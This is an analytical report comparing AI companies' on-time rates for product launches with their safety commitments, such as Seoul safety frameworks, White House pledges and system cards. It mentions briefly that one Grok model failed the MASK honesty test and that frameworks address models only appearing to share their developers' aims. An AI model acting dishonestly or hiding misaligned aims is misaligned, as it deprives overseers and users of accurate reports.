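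Eleven of the launches came within a week before or after the due date. Counting all of them as late would lower the on-time rate to 34%, and counting all of them as on time would raise it to 66%. The median delay among the ten late launches with a known delivery date is about three weeks, well below the 9.3-week average for late products in the survey by Wu and colleagues.

### Why vague dates are easier to meet

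Reports in late 2024 described OpenAI's GPT-5 as behind schedule and over budget, according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5*. But Altman had avoided naming a release date, so there was no public deadline to miss. On February 12, 2025, he wrote that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were "weeks/months" away, presumably meaning weeks for GPT-4.5 and months for GPT-5.

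On April 4 Altman announced a change of plans. In a post preserved by the programmer Simon Willison, he said OpenAI would release the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini "probably in a couple of weeks" and GPT-5 "in a few months". OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini 12 days later. Over the first weekend of August Altman warned users of "probable hiccups", which BGR, in *Sam Altman Teases 'A Ton' Of ChatGPT Updates*, took as a sign that GPT-5 might be delayed. OpenAI released GPT-5 that Thursday, August 7.

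GPT-5 was therefore five days early against the February promise if "months" can mean six, but 87 days late if it can mean only three. Against the April wording it was 58 days early, because the count starts again from the date of the new promise. Altman said in April that the delay was because OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had planned and because combining all the parts was proving harder than expected.

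The same pattern holds across the whole table. Companies kept six of the sixteen promises (38%) that named a particular day, week or month, or the end of a year. They kept thirteen of the other nineteen (68%), which gave a season, a year or a phrase such as "the coming months". A company can therefore improve its on-time record a lot by announcing vaguer dates.

A safety deadline such as "within thirty days" is narrow, so the fair benchmark from product launches is closer to 38% than to 54%. Both groups are small, though, and nine of the sixteen narrow promises came from xAI.

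Launch announcements can also be unclear about who will get the product. On May 13, 2024, OpenAI demonstrated advanced voice mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT and interrupt it, and promised a test version for paying subscribers in the coming weeks. In late June it postponed the test by a month. The first testers got access on July 30, but most subscribers waited until late September. Many viewers of the demonstration probably thought OpenAI was promising the product to all subscribers within weeks. Going by what it actually wrote, OpenAI missed the date for the test by 22 days and easily met the later date for the wide release.

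OpenAI first announced o3 in December 2024, for release shortly after o3-mini. It dropped the separate launch in February, then restored it in April and promised to release the model in two weeks, which it did. The model was 19 days late by the December announcement, although it would count as on time if the record began in April.

### xAI's many dates

xAI makes the Grok models. It became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026 and has since used the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI. Elon Musk, its founder, gives dates for nearly every model, often several for the same one, which makes xAI the easiest developer to check.

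Grok 4.5 had at least three launch dates. In April 2026 Musk said Grok 4.4 would come in early May and Grok 4.5 three weeks later, according to a second-hand account, ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models*. On May 25 he said the model that became Grok 4.5 had finished training and would be out in two to three weeks, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026). By July 8 the launch was set for July 9, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 launched on July 8. That was 38 days after the first date, 23 days after the second and one day before the third.

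Grok 4.4 seems to have been dropped. Musk had described it as a trillion-parameter model. At the end of June, Grok on X still ran on a model half that size, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026).

The next two launches were closer to schedule. Mullick's *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (2026) reports that in late July Musk promised Grok 4.6 "around August 7" and Grok 4.7 "a few weeks later". According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, five days after the date Musk named and two days beyond the allowance for "around".

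At the start of September he said Grok 4.7 would arrive in ten days, which The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* worked out as about September 12. The company's news page, SpaceXSI (2026), dates the launch to September 21, nine days late by that promise. The launch was on time by the earlier, vaguer promise of "a few weeks", unless that means four weeks at most, in which case it was 17 days late.

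Musk's dates are fairly good when a model is nearly ready and much worse when it is months away. In July 2024 he promised Grok 3 for the end of the year, and it came 48 days late. The trade publication R&D World describes Grok 5 as delayed from a planned launch at the end of 2025. xAI's news page still didn't list Grok 5 on October 14, 2026. The developer platform CometAPI gives the latest public target as the end of 2026, a year after the first one. This fits the view that promises slip mainly because companies make them too far ahead, whatever their subject. Safety commitments should therefore be compared with launches promised about equally far ahead, such as Grok 5 for a goal set a year in advance and Grok 4.6 for a report promised for next week.

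xAI has also kept dates. It released Grok 2 on August 13, 2024, according to xAI, within the month Musk had named. At the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, Musk's team promised a coding model in August, an agent able to handle several kinds of media in September, and a video model in October, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025) noted. The coding model arrived with three days to spare. The other two promises stay out of the table because their descriptions were generic enough to fit several later releases or none.

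### Models that never arrived

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it promised two more models later that year. The smaller one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, came out in November. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company still planned to release the larger one, Claude 3.5 Opus, but gave no date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 instead, in May 2025.

xAI also delayed Grok 3.5, then skipped it and released Grok 4 in July. Musk had promised Grok 3.5 for the first full week of May 2025, then said it needed "another week or so", as LatestLY's *Grok 3.5 Launch Delayed by xAI* (2025) reported.

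The table doesn't count a successor as delivery of the promised model, because a company could otherwise declare almost any later release to be the one it had promised. The same rule has to apply if a company replaces a promised safety report with a different document. It would also be reasonable to count each successor as late delivery, since customers presumably wanted a better model more than a particular version number. Claude 3.5 Opus would then be 142 days late and Grok 3.5 would be 59 days late, leaving Siri as the only possible non-delivery among promises at least a year old.

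The clearest long delay of a product with a public date is that of Siri's new features. In June 2024 Apple said that over the next year Siri would gain the ability to use personal information from a user's messages and other apps, understand what was on the screen and act inside apps. In March 2025 it said the work would take longer than it had thought. The deadline was June 10, 2025, and Siri still lacked these abilities at the end of 2025. Apple had shipped easier features from the same announcement on time. Splitting the announcement into three promises therefore gives Apple two successes and a failure, whereas counting it as one would have given Apple a single long delay.

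### Does one company drive the result?

xAI accounts for six of the sixteen misses. Without it, the on-time rate rises from 54% to 60% and the median slip stays at two days early. Leaving out Google as well raises the rate to 67%. Averaging the seven companies' own rates, so that a talkative executive counts no more than a quiet one, gives 61%. xAI therefore pulls the result down without creating it.

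Google's low rate is less informative than it appears. Two of its three misses were general releases of models that developers could already use in preview, and they were late by five and seven days. The third was more serious, because Google had promised the live camera feature from Project Astra for 2024 but only began giving it to paying subscribers in late March 2025.

The test matters more for companies that rarely give dates. Anthropic has only three rows and DeepSeek has one, although both have released many models. If seven of Anthropic's launches without a prior date counted as punctual, its rate would rise from 67% to 90%, even though it would be no better at keeping promises. DeepSeek's perfect score comes from five code libraries that it promised a few days ahead.

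Such companies would show more launch delays if leaked dates were counted. Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Meta had moved the release of Llama 4 Behemoth, which was to be its largest model, to June and then to "fall or later". But Meta had never publicly committed to a date, and it had not released the model by the end of 2025.

DeepSeek's successors to R1 also missed release dates reported in the press, though DeepSeek had not announced those dates itself. Reports said a model called R2 would come out in early May 2025, but it was not released that year. Other reports put DeepSeek V4 in mid-February 2026, and a preview came out on April 24.

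Counting Behemoth, R2 and V4 as late launches would lower the overall on-time rate to 50%, Meta's to 50% and DeepSeek's to 33%. So the quieter companies look punctual partly because they say little. But these cases don't show that they are as late as xAI, because reporters have more reason to pursue a troubled project than one that is going smoothly.

The rate also excludes GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of autumn 2026. In late August, eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) described it as the company's next major bet but gave no launch date. OpenAI released it in stages in September. If OpenAI had promised a date, the delivery date to compare it with would depend on whether the promise was for the first selected users or for everyone.

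### Goals for what AI will be able to do

Companies also set target dates for new AI abilities. These goals resemble safety research more than product launches do, because nobody knows in advance how to reach them.

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail. The first date has passed, but "intern" could mean different things. If it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under supervision, OpenAI probably met the goal. The August report by eWeek describes a demonstration, witnessed by *TIME*, in which 16 AI agents worked together on a research-level mathematics problem. If it means a system that a research team could leave alone for weeks, the demonstration doesn't show whether OpenAI met the goal. OpenAI gave no test when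 it set the goal, so the entry belongs under "unknown".

Altman also told *TIME* that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2026. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That goal isn't due until December 31, when OpenAI will be judging its own unreleased system, much as developers decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

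Musk's forecasts have the same problem. At the launch of Grok 4, he suggested that Grok could discover useful new technologies by late 2025 and new physics by the end of 2026, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. He gave no criteria for judging either forecast. In April 2026 he posted that "Grok 5 is AGI", as ITPUB reported, months before anyone outside the company could use Grok 5.

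One of Musk's goals was specific enough to check. On June 28, 2026, he said xAI intended to release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS. Grok 4.5 can count for July. Musk described August's release, Grok 4.6, as the same 1.5-trillion-parameter model with better fine-tuning, which is training applied to an existing model. xAI therefore missed the goal in August, though it would appear to have met it if we checked only whether a new Grok came out each month. September's Grok 4.7 was larger, at 2.1 trillion parameters.

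The 54% figure excludes these goals. Most of them cannot be scored, and including only those that can would favour whichever company worded its goals most carelessly.

### Products that companies cancelled

The usual measures can miss products that were cancelled rather than delayed. On April 1, 2026, *Forbes* published a list of OpenAI products and deals that were dead, delayed or still undecided, and QOSHE carried part of it as *The OpenAI Graveyard* (2026). The list mixes these outcomes, which need separate entries.

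OpenAI released the first version of Sora, its video generator, in December 2024, within the year it had promised, and a standalone app in the autumn of 2025. It announced the app's closure in March 2026, about six months after launch. eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More* reported that employees saw Sora as a drain on computing power that OpenAI needed to compete with Anthropic and Google. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) adds that closing it removed copyright and safety risks ahead of a planned stock market listing. Sora still counts as delivered on time, because a promise to launch a product doesn't cover how long it will run.

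OpenAI also launched and then scaled back Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods inside ChatGPT. According to ArcaMax, OpenAI said the first version was not flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts instead. By August OpenAI was winding down its Atlas web browser too. A record of launch dates would show no failure in any of these cases, although customers lost something they had been using.

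In December 2025 OpenAI announced a three-year partnership in which Disney would invest $1 billion and license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. Some of the videos were due to appear on Disney's streaming service in 2026. Digital Production (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the deal never formally closed and no money changed hands. OpenAI ended both the deal and Sora before the end of 2026.

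The on-time rate counts only promises already due, so it leaves out promises cancelled early, as the Disney videos show. These cancellations need their own entry. Otherwise, a company could also improve its safety record by withdrawing a commitment shortly before the deadline.

Other entries in the *Forbes* inventory were still open, including a hardware device designed with Jony Ive, formerly of Apple, and a social network that would use biometric checks. The chip deals are even harder to count as missed promises. In a summary of the *Forbes* article, Phuong Linh notes that the chipmaker AMD agreed to give OpenAI up to 160 million shares as data centres met certain milestones, and that AMD had handed over none by the end of 2025. This was not a delay if the milestones had not been reached.

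Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* reports that OpenAI also told TechCrunch it would launch a jobs platform by mid-2026. It is unknown whether that platform, or xAI's promised agent and video model, launched on time. Adding all three to the table would put the overall on-time rate between 50% and 58%, depending on how many did.

The inventory can't provide a cancellation rate, because *Forbes* looked for products that had failed or stalled. It does show that OpenAI readily drops products that cost too much or distract from better business. In January 2026 Fidji Simo, then head of its applications business, defended video, shopping, a browser and devices as parts of one strategy, but two months later OpenAI was closing the video app.

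## Checking commitments made to governments

Nine of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 published a safety framework by the deadline. That is 56%, close to the 54% of announced launches that were on time. At least ten of the sixteen late launches eventually happened, with a median delay of about three weeks, but of the seven companies that missed the Seoul deadline, only xAI appears to have published a framework since.

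The commitments made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit are the clearest test of safety promises because so many companies promised the same document by the same day. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, shows that the signatories agreed to demonstrate how they were meeting the commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" in time for the next AI summit, in France. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as February 10, 2025, the day that summit opened, so the companies had 265 days.

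In eight numbered paragraphs, the companies promised to assess a model's risks before releasing it and to explain how outsiders help check their work. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to say what would happen if a model reached one. If they could not keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model at all, a pledge that the UK government included among the main points of its announcement. Because the companies promised thresholds, it is doubtful that a document without them meets the commitment.

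### Who met the Seoul deadline

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, maintains *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the published documents. The table sorts the sixteen original signatories by outcome.

| Outcome | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Published one after signing, by February 10, 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | 6 |
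| Published a draft on time and the final version late | xAI | 1 |
| Published a related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 4 |

IBM and Samsung both count as misses because, although they did some work, neither produced the document it had promised. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on the user's device.

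Three of the nine successes are weak evidence of punctuality. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the signing. The launch record leaves out products announced only on the day they shipped, and the same reasoning applies to promises already kept when they were made. Without those three companies, six of thirteen were on time, or 46%.

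Naver published its framework in mid-2024, and the other five companies published theirs between February 3 and February 10, 2025. Five companies in three countries are unlikely to have finished in the same eight days for unrelated reasons, so the deadline probably led them to publish frameworks that would otherwise have come later or not at all. The Seoul signatories did fairly well compared with launch promises that had similarly specific dates, of which companies kept only 38%.

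Four more companies signed later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK government added new names to its official list on February 7, 2025, three days before the deadline. Magic already had a framework, and 01.AI and MiniMax have not published one, according to METR's list. Nvidia has published one, but it isn't clear whether it met the deadline. The on-time rate for all twenty signatories is therefore 50% or 55%.

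The number of companies with published safety frameworks seems to have stopped growing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, the same number Zhu counted in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 3, 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published one. By that date they were 478 days late. METR's December list is the latest check on Inflection AI, IBM, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi.

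If none of the six has published since those checks, the share never delivered is 38%, compared with 7% to 11% for launches. Mistral may have written a framework without releasing it. The company signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office but to publish a summary only where that helps control the risks. A confidential framework would satisfy the code but still break the Seoul promise to publish.

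The deadline applied to every organisation that signed, with no exemption for those whose models were behind. Some of the six could reply that they had nothing to publish, because the commitments cover only frontier models, which the text defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Few people would put a system built to run on a phone in that class. But a company that doubted it would ever build a frontier model could have declined to sign, instead of taking credit for a promise it thought didn't apply to it.

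A bigger weakness of the comparison with launches is that it involves different companies. None of the six appears in the launch table. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI appear in both records. Four of those five met the Seoul deadline, and all five have now published a framework, but together they met only 16 of 31 launch dates (52%). These leading developers therefore did better on this promise than on their product launches. The evidence is thin, though, because three of them already had a framework when they signed. Of the other two, Meta published a week early and xAI missed the deadline.

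### xAI's six-month delay

xAI published a draft around the time of the summit in France. In it, xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development" and planned to release an updated version "within three months". The draft therefore did not cover Grok 3, which xAI released on February 17.

The Midas Project calculated a deadline of May 10 by counting three months from February 10. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported on May 13 that xAI had missed it, and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) repeated the story a day later. The two articles amount to one piece of evidence, because both rely on the Midas Project and both mistakenly place the February draft at the Seoul summit, held nine months before the draft.

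xAI (2025) dated the final framework August 20. That is 191 days after the Seoul deadline and 102 days after the date xAI had set itself. The second figure is slightly uncertain because the draft's file name contains the date February 20. If the three months ran from then, the slip was 92 days.

xAI's product record from the same months is no simple contrast. It had promised Grok 3.5 for the week ending May 11, so it missed a model and a safety document on the same weekend. But it released Grok 4 on time on July 9, when the framework was 60 days overdue, so it could evidently meet a date that summer. One could answer that xAI only said it "planned" to update the draft, and that nobody should hold a company to a plan. The launch table counts plans of that kind as promises, however, and xAI set a low bar for itself here, since even a second draft in May would have kept its word.

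OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was still labelled a beta when the Seoul deadline passed, and the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements* (2025) links to a file with "beta" in its name. The framework still counts as delivered because OpenAI was already applying it to the models it released, whereas xAI's draft applied to models that did not yet exist.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the finished framework does very little to reduce risk. The framework's limit for releasing a model is based on MASK, the honesty test that Grok Code Fast 1 failed a week later. AI Lab Watch objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. xAI says in the framework that it plans to add limits based on other tests.

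xAI (2025) issued a replacement dated December 31, the day before California's SB 53 came into force, and xAI (2026) another on June 30. A company that had missed two voluntary dates by months was thus a day early for a legal one. This fits the experiment by Buehler and colleagues in which students met external deadlines far more often than their own predictions. It is a single case, though, and by December xAI only had to revise a framework instead of writing its first.

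### When a thin document counts as a miss

So far a framework has counted as delivered if it exists and covers severe risks. In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, the Midas Project also judges what the documents contain and, where there is evidence, whether companies follow them. It announced the results nine days after the deadline (The Midas Project, 2025). Ten of the sixteen signatories had failed to fulfil every component of the commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

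Seven of those ten had published no finished framework. The other three, including Meta, had published documents by the deadline, but the Midas Project found them incomplete. It also criticised companies that passed, including OpenAI and Microsoft, for vague thresholds that did not cover all the serious risks. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own or only appear to share their developers' aims.

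A simpler check is whether each document contains the parts that the Seoul text called for. METR's December 2025 comparison found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks, and conditions for halting a release also in nine. Naver's framework has no capability thresholds, and Cohere's has neither thresholds nor halting conditions. Cohere wrote mainly about risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination, rather than the severe risks that governments had in mind.

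| What counts as delivery by February 10, 2025 | Companies | On-time rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any framework for severe risks, including a draft | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| A framework in use | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| A framework in use, with capability thresholds and conditions for halting a release | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| Every component, as judged by the Midas Project | 6 of 16 | 38% |

The third row is approximate because METR compared the framework versions current in late 2025, and some companies had revised theirs since the deadline. Amazon would also be excluded if the framework had to include conditions for halting development as well as release.

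The case for a strict standard is that some frameworks contain conditions that cancel much of what they promise. Meta commits to certain security measures only as far as they are "commercially practicable". Under Google's framework, as revised in February 2025, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other companies do something similar. The Seoul text has no exception for commercial convenience or for what rivals do. A company has hardly promised not to release a dangerous model if it may do so whenever holding back would cost too much.

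However, the Seoul text asked companies to "set out" thresholds and processes, and it acknowledged that their approaches might change as the science developed. Two people who agree that a document exists may well disagree about whether its thresholds are too vague, and an organisation founded to watch AI companies is likely to be stricter than most.

The looser standard is fairer for a comparison with launches, because a model counts as delivered on the day the public can use it, even if it is slow, unreliable or worse than the demonstration. Judging frameworks on quality while accepting any working product would bias the comparison against safety. The 56% is therefore the figure to compare with the launch record, while the 38% is the share of signatories that also met the stricter standard.

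### What the White House study measured

The White House commitments of 2023 had no deadline. According to the government's announcement, companies undertook them "immediately", so the only natural due date is the day each company signed. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models can do.

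Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using evidence the companies had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%). The average is given as 53% in one version of the paper and 52% in another, and the listed company scores average 52.5%.

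In one of their vaguest promises, the companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which try to stop people from misusing a company's products. Wang and colleagues counted this promise as met only if a company explicitly identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both.

The researchers then searched each company's policies, reports and blog posts by hand, and put a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find pages they had missed. Two researchers independently scored every company, each giving a source and a quotation. Across the whole study they agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the full group settled the rest by discussion. Only Google and Inflection AI earned the point on this indicator. They had written that safety assessments were part of their launch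 preparations and that their teams could use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

The other fourteen companies scored zero, including OpenAI, which could have had a powerful team without publishing anything about its authority. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, promised publication, so a zero on any of the other seven may only mean that a company published nothing about it.

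Low scores are hardest to interpret for the commitment to protect model weights. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section also gives an average of 22.9%, but that would require eleven of the 48 available points, and the other five companies could have earned at most ten in total.) Some of the zeros may reflect poor security, but others may come from companies with good security, which have sensible reasons not to describe their defences to potential attackers.

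Because these are promises to do something internally, this report counts the missing points as unknown, not as failures. The companies demonstrated eight of 48 points, so true compliance lies between 17% and 100%. That range is too wide for comparing safety with products, but it supports Wang and colleagues' recommendation that future agreements state what evidence would show that a company has complied.

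The scores can also be too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Eight of the sixteen companies made no such models and got the points automatically, while the other eight averaged 84%. All sixteen also received a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, whether or not they had shared anything there.

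The scores don't measure whether the companies acted on time. A safeguard introduced the week after a company signed gets the same point as one introduced in December 2024, seventeen months after the first companies signed. Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the study, which may explain part of its low score. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, but both groups had at least fifteen months, so Wang and colleagues doubt that having more time explains the gap.

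Measuring punctuality would require finding the date when each company first met each indicator. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, received the point for sharing information with the government because they signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, thirteen months after promising to act immediately. That gap is not a fair measure of their delay, because the institute did not exist when they made the promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report on each commitment six months after making it, which would at least have set one date for checking the White House commitments.

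### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index covers more recent evidence, but it is further from testing whether companies kept their promises. The institute collected public documents and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. It sorted the evidence into six areas and passed it to the seven reviewers. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each area and then averaged the six areas.

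| Company | Promised a framework in Seoul | Had published one by June 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
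| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F (0.33) |

Mistral broke a public promise to publish a safety framework and DeepSeek never made that promise, but both got an F for safety frameworks. Z.ai broke the same promise as Mistral and got the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign it. The institute attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades mostly to the regulations they work under. The grades may reasonably measure how much protection each company offers the public, but they don't measure whether it keeps its promises.

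The Seoul commitments are one of the Index's 37 indicators, and the only one that checks a promise with a shared deadline. The indicator is grouped with nine others under information sharing, and reviewers set their own weights, so readers can't calculate how much a missing framework lowered a company's score. The indicator also doesn't record dates, so xAI, which was six months late, is listed as having signed and published, just like Meta, which was early. The Index also found that four companies weakened their pledges to pause, but those companies rewrote their promises rather than delivering them late.

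Ratings on the same indicator can depend on what companies disclose. The late 2025 edition, in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, meaning that most of its policies and safeguards were in operation, and cited the company's survey response. The Institute could not determine how far Meta had implemented its own framework. In the summer of 2026, xAI did not answer the survey, and its rating on the Index fell to "in progress". Meta did answer, and its rating rose to "substantially implemented". Both companies may have changed their practices, but the change in which company answered the survey could also have produced the new ratings.

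The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about its good ones. These limitations affect both the Index and the White House study.

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded only the text of the twelve published frameworks. They compared each one with 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 51%, so standards that no AI company could meet cannot fully explain the low marks.

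These percentages rate the content of each framework, not the company's compliance with it, so a company that ignored a strong framework would still score well. They don't measure punctuality either. Cohere met the Seoul deadline with the lowest-scoring document of the twelve. But the vague wording behind many of the low scores matters for punctuality, because nobody can show that a promise is late if they can't tell whether the company has kept it.

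AI Lab Watch, a project by researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks, including how they test their models and what safety research they publish. He last updated it in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so it can't show whether companies kept promises due in 2026. A sister site, AI Safety Claims, examines companies' arguments that their models are safe. Both sites are more like expert reviews than logs of deadlines.

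The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a research centre at Stanford University, covers how much companies reveal about their most important models, including the data and computing power used to build them. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists reports on thirteen companies for the December 2025 edition, seven submitted by the companies themselves and six compiled by the Stanford team. IBM was willing to share information and wrote its own report for the index, but METR does not credit it with the framework it promised in Seoul.

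Anthropic comes first in the Midas Project's tracker, the Future of Life Institute's Index and SaferAI's scores, but the three are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The institute took its criteria for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI. It also used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. An error or questionable judgement in one project could therefore reappear in another and look like confirmation.

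## Checking safety reports and outside tests due at launch

Leading AI developers published a safety report on launch day for 18 of the 24 releases in the table below, or 75%. Three reports came three to six weeks late, and three releases apparently never got a report of their own.

These system cards allow the cleanest comparison between safety work and products. The same company is due to release the model and the report at the same time, so a gap can't be explained by differences between companies or by how far ahead they made their promises. The slip is the number of days from the launch to the report. However, if a company holds a model back until its report is ready, both come out on the same day and outsiders can't see that the launch was delayed.

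The promise to publish reports dates from the White House commitments of July 2023. Nolan and Kahn recount that Google and other companies agreed to publish one for every major release more powerful than the current state of the art. Each report was to cover the company's safety tests, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and again in Seoul in 2024. xAI promised less because it signed only the Seoul commitments.

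None of these texts explicitly requires the report to appear on launch day, but that is still the sensible reading, because a report on a model's risks is most useful to people deciding whether to use it.

| Release | Launched | Report published | Gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: o3-mini | Jan 31, 2025 | Jan 31, 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI: Deep Research | Feb 2, 2025 | Feb 25, 2025 | +23 |
| xAI: Grok 3 | Feb 17, 2025 | None found | |
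| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 24, 2025 | Feb 24, 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.5 | Feb 27, 2025 | Feb 27, 2025 | 0 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 25, 2025 | Apr 16, 2025 | +22 |
| Meta: first Llama 4 models | Apr 5, 2025 | Apr 5, 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 | Apr 14, 2025 | None | |
| OpenAI: o3 and o4-mini | Apr 16, 2025 | Apr 16, 2025 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | 0 |
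| xAI: Grok 4 | Jul 9, 2025 | Aug 20, 2025 | +42 |
| OpenAI: open-weights models | Aug 5, 2025 | Aug 5, 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Aug 7, 2025 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | Sep 29, 2025 | 0 |
| xAI: Grok 4.1 | Nov 17, 2025 | Nov 17, 2025 | 0 |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 18, 2025 | Nov 18, 2025 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | Nov 24, 2025 | 0 |
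| OpenAI: GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | Dec 11, 2025 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | Feb 5, 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | Feb 5, 2026 | 0 |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 19, 2026 | Feb 19, 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 Thinking | Mar 5, 2026 | Mar 5, 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 5, 2026 | None of its own | |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | Sep 3, 2026 | 0 |

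Anthropic was on time for all five of its listed releases, OpenAI for nine of twelve, Google for two of three, Meta for its only one and xAI for one of three. The list omits everything that Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI released after March 2026, so it can't show whether their habits have changed since. It probably makes the companies look slightly worse than they are, because it includes several releases that drew complaints and leaves out minor updates that came with a report.

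The same five companies met only 52% of their announced launch dates. A safety report's deadline moves with the launch, so this figure doesn't show that the companies take reports more seriously than launches. In a quarter of these cases, the company launched without a report when it could have waited.

### Which launch day counts

Deep Research is an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI released it to subscribers on its most expensive plan on February 2, 2025, and to other paying subscribers on February 25, the day it published the system card. The card was on time only if the wider release counts as the launch.

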